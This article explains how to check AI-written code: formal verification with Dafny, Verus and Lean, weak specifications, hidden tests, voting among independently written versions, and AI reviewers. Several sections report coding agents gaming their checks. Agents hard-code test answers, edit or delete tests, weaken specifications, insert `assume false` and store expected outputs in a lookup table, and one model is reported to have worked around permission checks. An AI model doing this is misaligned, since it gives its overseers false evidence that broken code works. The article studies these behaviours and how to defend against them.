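Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, so they are hard to find by reading the two versions side by side. Running both versions on generated inputs could have exposed some of them. For example, if a generator had produced random UTF-16 files without restricting their length, about half would have had an odd number of bytes. The old version would have read those files, but the new one would have crashed.

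The old version wasn't a perfect reference either. The translation copied a mistake in the Zig code, where a list could run one place past its end, and the lower limit on file names then meant that real projects could trigger it. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the first Rust release fixes.

At least one test failed because the new Rust version of Bun could read a file that the old version could not. The test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old version would run out of the memory set aside for such work. The Rust version needed less of that memory.

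After the merge, the team set up a fuzzer, a program that continuously generates unusual inputs, for every part of Bun that reads a file format. By July it had run that code 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests, which people review before merging.

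## Proving that code meets a formal specification

Formal verification checks code against its specification for every valid input, whereas even 100 billion test runs cover only some inputs. A developer writes the specification in a mathematical language, and a proof checker uses logic to confirm that the code meets it, without running the code.

### From a contract to a proof

Here is `split_bill` in Dafny, a programming language with verification built in:

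```dafny
method SplitBill(total: int, n: int) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires total >= 0 && n >= 1
  ensures |shares| == n
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
{
  var q, r, i := total / n, total % n, 0;
  shares := [];
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n && |shares| == i
    invariant Sum(shares) == i * q + (if i < r then i else r)
  {
    shares := shares + [if i < r then q + 1 else q];
    i := i + 1;
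  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must meet. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the method guarantees in return: there are n shares, and they add up to the total. (The code omits the definition of `Sum` and a short hint about it. The rule that shares differ by at most one cent is also missing, for now.)

A verifier can't check the loop one pass at a time, because n could be any size. The developer therefore supplies loop invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The second invariant here is that the sum after i diners equals i times q, plus one cent for each of those diners who pays extra.

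Dafny first checks that the statement is true before the loop starts, when there are no shares and both sides are 0. It then checks that if the statement holds before a pass through the loop, it holds afterwards. At the end, i equals n and r is less than n, so the sum is nq + r, which is the total by the definition of a remainder. For 10 cents and 3 diners, the sum goes from 0 to 4, then 7, then 10.

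The agent's faulty one-liner charges everyone q, so the shares add up to nq. This sum equals the total only when the remainder is zero, so Dafny would reject the code without running it on any bills.

### Solvers and interactive provers

Dafny turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which tries to show that no input can break the contract. Verus does the same for Rust programs. The developer writes the contract and the invariants, and adds hints where the solver can't complete the proof. A failed proof therefore doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, because the solver may only need another hint.

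Lean is an interactive prover. The user writes the proof in steps, some of which call automatic procedures, and a small core program checks the result. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a trade-off in which interactive proofs take longer to write than more automated ones but can express a wider range of mathematics.

### What a proof covers, and what it takes on trust

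The proof of `SplitBill` covers every bill and table size that the precondition allows, including combinations that no tester would think of. But it establishes only what the contract states, and it depends on several things outside the proof.

The proof holds for the running program only if the tools are sound, which for Dafny means the verifier, the solver it uses and the compiler. The hardware must also run the compiled code correctly, and the unverified code that calls the method must meet its precondition. If a web page violates the precondition by sending zero diners, the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

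The proof may also describe a simplified version of the program. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) translates Rust programs into Lean and replaces many machine numbers with ideal ones. The resulting proofs show that an algorithm is mathematically correct, but they can't rule out rounding errors or overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it.

Verifying changes to existing Python projects requires even more trust. To verify fixes for real issues, *SWE-Proof* models only the new or changed code and summarises the functions it calls as axioms, statements accepted without proof. It also has to show that the verified code matches the Python patch. Part of the guarantee still rests on testing, because the pipeline checks the axioms with generated inputs and compares the verified reference code with the real function on at least 100,000 more.

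### How well AI writes verified code

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
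| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder partly because the code has to respect the limits of machine numbers, and that the models' training in Lean was mostly on mathematics. The tasks also differed somewhat between languages, so the results in the table aren't strictly comparable.

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three languages more fairly, using matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in each. In the table below, the first figure is the share of tasks with a verified solution. The second is the share left after a language model removed solutions that cheated or used a different algorithm from the one requested.

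| Model and attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49% → 43% | 14% → 12% | 23% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 56% → 40% | 26% → 25% | 9% → 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 15 rounds | 42% → 30% | 8% → 6% | 5% → 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44% → 29% | 13% → 10% | 26% → 14% |

Dafny is still the easiest of the three, but textbook algorithms are much harder than the mostly simple functions in the 2025 benchmark. Some of the solutions the filter removed give correct answers. For example, a model might prove a simpler, slower method than the one it was asked for.

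Speed was also the problem in Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), *AxDafny*. Their agent had up to 20 attempts at each of 250 competition problems in Dafny and solved 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in a single attempt. They then converted the verified solutions to the 200 easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's tests. Of the 127 resulting programs, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not cover speed, and Dafny's conversion to Python also produces slow code.

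Newer models do far better on some tasks. Li and Wang gave eight agents 159 Rust programs, translated into Lean, with specifications that people had written. The agents only had to supply the proofs:

| Model | 93 smaller programs | 66 larger programs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2% | 50.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.8% | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.2% | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.1% | 3.0% | 10.7% |
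| GLM 5.3 | 16.1% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Unfamiliar tools explain some of the low scores. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a general guide to the translation tool and its library, with no solutions in it, the number of programs it had proved rose from 17 to 51.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write and prove whole multi-module Lean projects based on real software. Given 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting finished 27 of 43 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8 and Claude Sonnet 5 finished 2. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but left more than a third of the projects unfinished, so the share of specifications proved can be misleading on its own.

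A score is hard to interpret without knowing the model and the number of attempts. On Verina, an older Lean benchmark, Li and Wang list a best result of 3.2%, which comes from one attempt by early OpenAI models. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a result of 96.8% that the company Harmonic reported in 2025.

### Specifications that allow too much

The contract for `SplitBill` requires n shares that add up to the total. A method that returned [10, 0, 0] for a 10-cent bill would meet it, and so would one that returned [12, -1, -1]. Dafny would correctly accept either method, because the fault is in the specification.

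Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give a precise test for this. Let Q(x, y) mean that the postcondition accepts output y for input x. The outputs that the specification allows for x are then

A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }.

A specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every valid input x, and weak if it contains more than one for some valid input. Two programs can both verify against a weak specification and still return different outputs on the same valid input.

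| Rules for three whole-cent shares of a 10-cent bill | Allowed outputs |
|---|---|
| They add up to the bill | Infinitely many |
| They also cannot be negative | 66, including [10, 0, 0] |
| They also differ by at most one cent | 3: [4, 3, 3], [3, 4, 3] and [3, 3, 4] |
| The larger shares also come first | 1: [4, 3, 3] |

To check that a method's specification is strong, the tool DafnyCert calls the method twice on the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the outputs are equal. Dafny can use only the specification, not the method's code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification determines the output.

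If the proof fails, DafnyCert looks for evidence that the specification is weak. It makes mutants of the method, keeps those that still verify, and runs them and the original on generated inputs. With the one-cent rule in place, a version of `SplitBill` that gave the extra cents to the last diners would still verify, but its output would differ from the original's on a 10-cent bill. That version and the 10-cent input form a certificate that anyone can recheck.

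Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, 91.3% of them automatically. They found 3,323 weak specifications and 587 strong ones. Most verified software won't have such a high share of weak specifications, because the larger benchmark set out to include a weak specification for every problem. More worryingly, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong in that benchmark's single-method files were weak.

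One of these specifications was for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returned 462. A mutated version that always returned 0 also passed verification.

In a sample with 431 weak specifications, replacing the whole method with a mutant that returned a default value was enough to expose about 69% of them. A developer can apply the same test by asking whether a method that did nothing useful would meet the contract.

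Specialists make these mistakes too. Silva and colleagues report that an earlier tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug allowed an incorrect program to verify. They also describe IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. Its code ensured that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. Researchers removed the protection with a small patch, and the system still verified, even though a repeated request could now take effect more than once.

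A verifier can accept AI-written code that has no useful specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier research system that writes Python by way of Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny still checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answers were right in general.

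Vempaty and colleagues' system requires at least one postcondition of each method to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Specifications that misstate the task are a likely cause, although mistaken tests could also produce these failures.

### When more than one answer is right

By this definition, the restaurant owner's full specification is weak because it allows both [4, 3, 3] and [3, 4, 3], as the owner wanted. Silva and colleagues accept that a weak specification is necessarily incomplete only if the task has a single intended answer. A route planner, for example, may return any of several equally short routes, and leaving the choice open lets developers improve the program later without changing its specification.

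The freedom is harmless only if nothing else depends on the choice. Suppose the app always charges the first share to the person who made the booking. A new version that moved the extra cent from the first share to the last would still verify, but it would change what that person pays. A certificate of weakness helps because it shows the owner one bill with two answers, and the owner can judge whether both are acceptable much more easily than whether a formula is complete.

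A strong specification can still be wrong. A contract that requires every diner to pay `total / n`, rounded down, allows exactly one output for each bill, but it leaves the restaurant short when the bill doesn't divide evenly. The agent's faulty one-liner would verify against it.

### Shortcuts that evaluations must rule out

An agent that has to satisfy a checker may change the question instead of proving the answer. With `SplitBill` it could do so in several ways:

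| Shortcut | Example | Why the checker accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a postcondition | Delete `Sum(shares) == total` | Nothing requires the shares to add up |
| Narrow the precondition | Add `total % n == 0` | The proof covers only bills that divide evenly |
| Assume a falsehood | Write `assume false` in the code | Anything follows from a false statement |
| Empty a definition | Move the rules into a helper called `FairSplit` and define it as always true | Every result counts as fair |

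The second is easy to miss because it removes nothing from the contract. The faulty one-liner would pass, just as it did when an agent excluded uneven bills from a property-based test. Lean's version of the third is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

The simplest defence is to keep the specification out of the agent's reach. Before grading, Ye and colleagues take a fresh version of the project and copy in only the parts that the agent was allowed to edit. They also reject proofs that rely on unapproved axioms, and use fixed rules and a language model to look for subtler tricks. These checks matter even with strong models. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting failed to complete, 14% counted as failures because the grader judged the attempt to be cheating.

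A proof can also be vacuous because its assumptions contradict one another. If the precondition required n to be both at least 1 and less than 1, no valid input would exist, and every program would meet the contract. DafnyCert checks for this by having Dafny try to prove a plainly false statement. If Dafny succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. They may still be contradictory if it fails, because the solver may have missed the contradiction.

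None of this helps if the original specification is weak. Tan trained a model to write Dafny programs, using the verifier's verdict as the reward. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's errors, a new training run raised the share of verified solutions from 9.7% to 31.1%, a lower but more trustworthy result.

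### Whether proof is affordable for ordinary software

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to Tan, published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, and large ones took experts years. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that verified software is rare because of the effort of writing proofs by hand, and reports that general coding agents now outperform specialised proof systems. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues that AI is also removing the effort of writing specifications.

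There is good evidence that agents make proofs cheaper. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 ended with a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof per project. Few companies would pay people to write that much, but an agent can do it in about an hour, and nobody has to read the proof because the checker verifies it. Silva and colleagues paid an average of $0.27 per method for Claude Sonnet 5 to complete the certificates that their automatic search had missed. The methods were small, but some certificates needed dozens of lines of proof.

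Sometimes the specification also takes almost no work to write, because a developer who wants faster code with the same results can use the old version. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents produced improvements of this general kind, with machine-checked proofs, in applications that had been moved into Lean.

For new behaviour, a correct formal specification can help an AI agent, but one the agent writes itself may not. *SWE-Proof* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues. The agent resolved 85.0% without a formal specification and 94% to 96% when given a correct one, depending on the verification tool. About seven points of that gain remained after accounting for the specification's help in locating the code to edit. When the agent had to write its own specification, it resolved 84% to 86%, about the same as without one.

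Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other AI agents. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the behaviour that the issue required. This was a bigger obstacle than the proofs or errors in the rules it did write. The correct specifications came from a process that had access to the developers' fix and its tests, which a team working on a new issue doesn't have.

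Better models will probably write more complete specifications, but they can't deduce a preference that nobody has expressed. A proof assistant can at least expose some faulty specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, which uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed. An agent could prove, for instance, that three diners can't split 10 cents into equal shares of whole cents, but somebody would still have to decide which requirement to drop.

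Some requirements are also hard to express as preconditions and postconditions. *SWE-Proof*'s method handled 242 of 266 larger Python tasks with every tool tested. It failed on 22 with all the tools, mostly because those changes only renamed or moved code. Requirements about speed or a page's appearance need other checks.

For now, proof makes most sense for small pieces of code whose rules are short and stable and whose errors could do serious harm, such as functions that divide money or decide who may open a file. `SplitBill` qualifies because its rules take a few lines and an error could affect thousands of bills. If a team can't justify a proof, it can still use property-based tests to check its existing Python code against the same rules.

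## Keeping the checks independent of the code's author

An agent that can edit a specification can make a proof succeed by weakening the specification, and an agent that can see or edit tests can similarly get incorrect code to pass them. A checker that the agent can't influence may still accept incorrect code if it misreads the request in the same way the agent did. In both cases the check isn't independent of the code's author, so a pass is weak evidence that the code is correct.

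### Writing code to fit the tests

Suppose the agent's one-line `split_bill` fails the test `split_bill(10, 3) == [4, 3, 3]`, and the agent revises it:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    if (total, n) == (10, 3):
        return [4, 3, 3]
    return [total // n] * n
```

The test now passes, but three people splitting 11 cents still pay only 9. Programmers call this kind of fix special-casing. The agent could also have changed the expected result to [3, 3, 3] or deleted the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which lists ways that coding agents cheat, classifies special-casing as "visible-test overfitting" and changes to the tests as "test-oracle tampering".

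The problem is older than AI agents. Earlier tools for automated program repair, such as GenProg, made many variants of a faulty program and used its tests to choose among them. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits Qi and colleagues with the term "plausible patch", for a patch that passes every test but is wrong, and Smith and colleagues with "overfitting patch". Wu and colleagues report that some of the early test setups checked only a weak substitute for the program's output. One setup, for the PHP language, used the patched interpreter to help determine whether its own tests passed. In the repair problems that Long and Rinard studied, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered right ones by orders of magnitude, so a tool that stopped at the first passing patch could easily stop at a wrong one. Novice programmers also wrote overfitting patches in Smith and colleagues'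 experiments.

Language models choose their edits far more sensibly than those tools did, but an agent that revises its code until the tests pass is still using the tests to choose a patch.

### How often agents do it

Agents seldom cheat outright when they can pass the tests honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial agents on 154 hard competition problems, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which either rejected valid answers or broke the problem's rules.

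| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the tests, same problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a partial solution that suited the tests, same problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 problems with faulty tests | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Gemini also deleted the test files in a few cases, but only after solving the problem, and seems to have been tidying up.

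*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests to contradict the written description, so agents can't pass honestly. It tells the agents to follow the description and counts any pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result in each SWE-bench task was altered, but 2.9% of the time on short, single-file problems.

The 76% was measured on impossible tests, so it doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where most tests can be passed. Still, impossible tests are not that rare, since OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken.

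Later models cheat less, though still often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

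Most code that fits its tests too closely involves no cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but the grouping code couldn't find the columns that a join had added.

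Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. One agent, asked for a C compiler, stored the expected output of each visible test in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

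The gap is better read as a measure of how far visible tests overstate the quality of the code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too strong. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest but imperfect programmer would also do worse on the hidden tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports a similar result for bug fixes. Of 100 agent patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests but failed stronger ones, 47% had faulty logic and 35% were incomplete, typically because they missed an edge case.

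### Safeguards and what they achieve

Zhong and colleagues measured several ways to reduce cheating on their impossible tasks:

| Safeguard | Effect on cheating | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to near zero | Agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Agents could still special-case |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
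| Tell the agent to stop and report faulty tests | On short problems, GPT-5 fell from over 85% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | Smaller effect on SWE-bench tasks |

The first result is nearly true by definition, since an agent can't deliberately match a wrong answer it has never seen. Read-only tests work best against models that cheat by editing the tests. Such edits accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on one set of tasks, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

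The option to stop seems to offer the best trade-off of the four. It has little downside on ordinary tasks and alerts somebody to the faulty test, which hiding the test does not.

Making a file read-only inside the agent's own environment still relies on that environment's permissions, and Anthropic reports rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks. A clean run is safer. In a clean run, a separate process copies only the program files from the agent's change into a fresh checkout, restores the original tests, and runs them where the agent has no access. Zhong and colleagues also restored any altered tests before scoring in their read-only experiment. A clean run fully protects against edited or deleted tests, but the special-cased `split_bill` would still pass.

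Exposing that function requires a held-out test, one whose content and results stay hidden from the author until the code is finished. The test could use a bill of 11 cents. Hiding the results matters as much as hiding the content, and Wu and colleagues classify a test as visible if its pass or fail verdicts help to choose the code, even when the agent never sees the test. Suppose each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing the hidden tests. If an agent submits ten wrong attempts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

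Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, found something similar with two older models. Among patches that passed AI-written tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. The researchers then had the models revise patches that had failed the AI-written tests. After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden ones. When Claude was told only whether a patch had passed or failed, 8 of 14 newly passing patches failed the hidden tests. The numbers are small, but hiding a test's text did not appear to help much when the model still learned the result.

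Showing the agent better tests has also had mixed results. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. Ahmed and colleagues gave their models the benchmark's real tests for each issue, and 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke something else.

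A held-out test can also be wrong, and the mistake is harder to notice because the agent can't see the test and point out the problem. In *SWE-ABS*, a manual inspection found that 53 of 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference fix. Such tests can reject correct code. A team therefore needs to check held-out tests against the specification before using them to reject code.

### Voting among separately written versions

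Hiding the tests doesn't help when the author and the checker make the same mistake. Engineers have long tried to address this by having several people or teams write the same program separately. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, all the versions run on each input and the majority answer is used.

If each of three versions fails on a proportion p of inputs, and the failures are independent, the proportion on which at least two fail together is

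3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The first term covers exactly two failures, which can happen in three ways, and the second covers three failures. For p = 10%, the result is 2.8%.

Now suppose the versions share a misunderstanding that makes them all fail on the same 5% of inputs, and their other failures are independent. Each version still fails on 10% of inputs, but the vote fails on about 5.8%. The shared mistake causes 5 of those 5.8 percentage points, and adding more versions can't bring the rate below 5%.

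In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote their own program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry.

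In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the same specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

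The main cause was again geometric. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions measured the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle can be far larger than necessary. Versions written by different agents in different languages made this mistake.

Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But this comparison overstates the benefit, because one very poor version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures. Without it, the single-version average would be about 173. About 68% of the groups of three never failed, and the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed faults specific to individual versions, but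 these figures suggest that nearly all the failing groups had a majority with the same fault, which voting left in place.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 competition problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded any solution that failed a few basic tests. A single remaining solution was fully correct 88% of the time. Voting among three solutions raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. The next table gives the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if solutions failed independently.

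| Source of the versions | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Using a different model helps far more than using a different prompt. But the best pair of models reached 97% with voting, while the better of the two reached 98% alone. If a team knows which model is strongest, using only that model is simpler and at least as good. The twelve models in the study did not include the largest available, and the stronger ones tended to share fewer failures with others, so the figures may improve with larger models.

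Comparing separately written versions of a function is more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding which result is correct. If two versions of `split_bill` return totals of 9 and 10 cents for the same bill, a developer knows to check that bill without having to trust either version. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because both versions can be wrong in the same way.

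### Two calculations that agreed on the wrong answer

A vote can fail even when the versions look nothing alike. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit. The software computed each published count twice, once in Python from the original files and once by querying a database of the results, and did not finish if the two counts disagreed. The two methods agreed on all seven published counts, but three of those counts were wrong.

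The worst error was in the number of objects that the catalogues disagreed were still in orbit. Both calculations gave 932, but the corrected figure is 220. Both had imported the same list of status codes and counted any code missing from it as "in orbit". One missing code marked a docking. For example, one catalogue ended its record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft when it docked with another vehicle, while the other recorded its later landing. The software therefore counted Gemini 8 as still in orbit in the first catalogue and reported a false disagreement.

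Rovai first corrected the figure to 261 after reading one catalogue's documentation, but that was also wrong. The catalogue's history of each object, in a file the software had never read, showed that 42 of the 261 disagreements weren't real. Some of the objects involved had survived collisions that the correction treated as fatal.

Rovai then gave the original faulty code to three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) and asked for a second calculation to check it. Some prompts asked for an independent calculation or forbade sharing any code. Of 75 attempts, 72 returned 932. In 30 trials the prompt also included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, and 29 of those attempts still returned 932. Some of the new programs quoted the definitions correctly in their comments and then made the same comparison as before. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the error, by stopping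 to list the codes that nobody had classified.

This result comes from one task and one family of models, which could not look anything up. But it fits the earlier experiments in which tests written with faulty code in view tended to accept its faults. Putting the word "independent" in a prompt seems to have little effect if the prompt also contains the existing code. As with tests, it is safer to withhold the code and give the checker only the requirement and the original data. Developers can also list everything that both calculations import, as Rovai did, and check each shared definition against its source. If the restaurant's till and its monthly accounts both call the faulty `split_bill`, both will show 9 cents for a 10-cent bill, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

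### How well AI reviewers find faults

Many teams now have another AI model read the change. These reviewers can be very good at spotting code that cheats on short problems. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 judged submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On the problems with sound tests, it caught every known case of cheating or partial solutions and raised one false alarm. But there were only 12 known cases, and people mostly checked submissions that an automated method had already flagged, so the judge may have missed others.

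Cheating is harder for AI monitors to catch in larger changes. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files.

Ordinary faults are even harder to detect, because the code may look normal. A table of stored answers is plainly wrong in a compiler, but `total // n`, which discards any leftover cents, is wrong only if someone needs them. Bansal and colleagues' bug-finding experiment is closer to this task. In it, even Claude Opus 4.6 failed on a quarter of the faulty programs when nobody told it there was a bug. A reviewer of a typical change would have a vaguer specification and more code to read, and would probably miss more.

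False alarms matter just as much, since most changes are correct. If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the rest, it will flag 60 faulty changes and 90 correct ones. A team can estimate both rates for its own reviewer by testing it on a mix of past changes that later proved faulty and others that have caused no trouble.

A reviewer from a different model family than the author's is probably better. The evidence is indirect, since Nogueira and colleagues compared models as authors rather than reviewers. They found that two programs by the same model were more likely to fail on the same inputs, and a model that overlooks a case when writing code may well overlook it when reading code. However, a weak model from another family could be a worse reviewer than a strong one from the same family. Changing the model also can't supply a requirement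 that nobody wrote down.

### Five things to record about the evidence

A report that "all tests pass" leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to judge the result. Wu and colleagues propose recording five things about any claim that a patch is correct. They developed the list by examining 33 studies and benchmarks, but a team can use it for its own changes:

| Part of the record | Questions to answer | A possible entry for `split_bill` |
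|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and from what? Did the author see them or their results? | A second model wrote them from the acceptance criteria. The agent saw neither the tests nor the results. |
| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and properties did the tests cover? | Bills of 0 cents or more, 1 to 50 diners, all four rules. Nobody tested speed. |
| Oracle dependence | Where did the expected results come from, and what do they share with the code? | The owner's criteria. The tests import nothing but the function. |
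| Execution integrity | Which tests ran, on which version, and did any crash, time out or get skipped? | All four ran in a fresh checkout. None crashed, timed out or was skipped. |
| Adjudication | Who settled disputed results, and on what grounds? | One test rejected [3, 3, 4]. The owner confirmed that order doesn't matter, and a developer corrected the test. |

Wu and colleagues advise against combining the five parts into a score, because strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a clean run of the test that expects [3, 3, 3] is not evidence that the function is correct.

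Execution integrity can affect the verdict on a patch. When researchers corrected how SWE-bench Verified's test logs were read, the verdicts on 79 patches changed. Software can fill in much of the information on execution integrity from the logs, along with the origin of each test.

Adjudication takes more judgement. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five professional developers each judged the same 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. The record therefore needs to allow "undecided" as an answer and include the input that caused the dispute, so that later readers can see what is unresolved. Wu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different people would fill in the record the same way, or whether it saves reviewers time.

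## What maintainability checks measure, and what they miss

Many teams also run automatic checks of maintainability, or how easy the code will be to change later. The results usually appear beside the test results on the pull request, so a reviewer can easily mistake a clean maintainability report for evidence that the code works.

### What the usual checks compute

Most of these checks are static, meaning a tool reads the code without running it. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. It is 1 for a function with no branches or loops and goes up by 1 for each one added. Cognitive complexity also adds a penalty for nesting one branch or loop inside another. Other tools count lines, search for copied passages, check the code against style rules, or map which parts of a program depend on which others.

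Here is the agent's faulty one-liner again:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

And here is an ugly version that deals out the bill one cent at a time and meets the specification:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    a = []
    for i in range(n):
        a.append(0)
    x = total
    while x > 0:
        for i in range(n):
            if x > 0:
                a[i] = a[i] + 1
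                x = x - 1
    return a
```

| Check | Tidy version | Ugly version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 5 |
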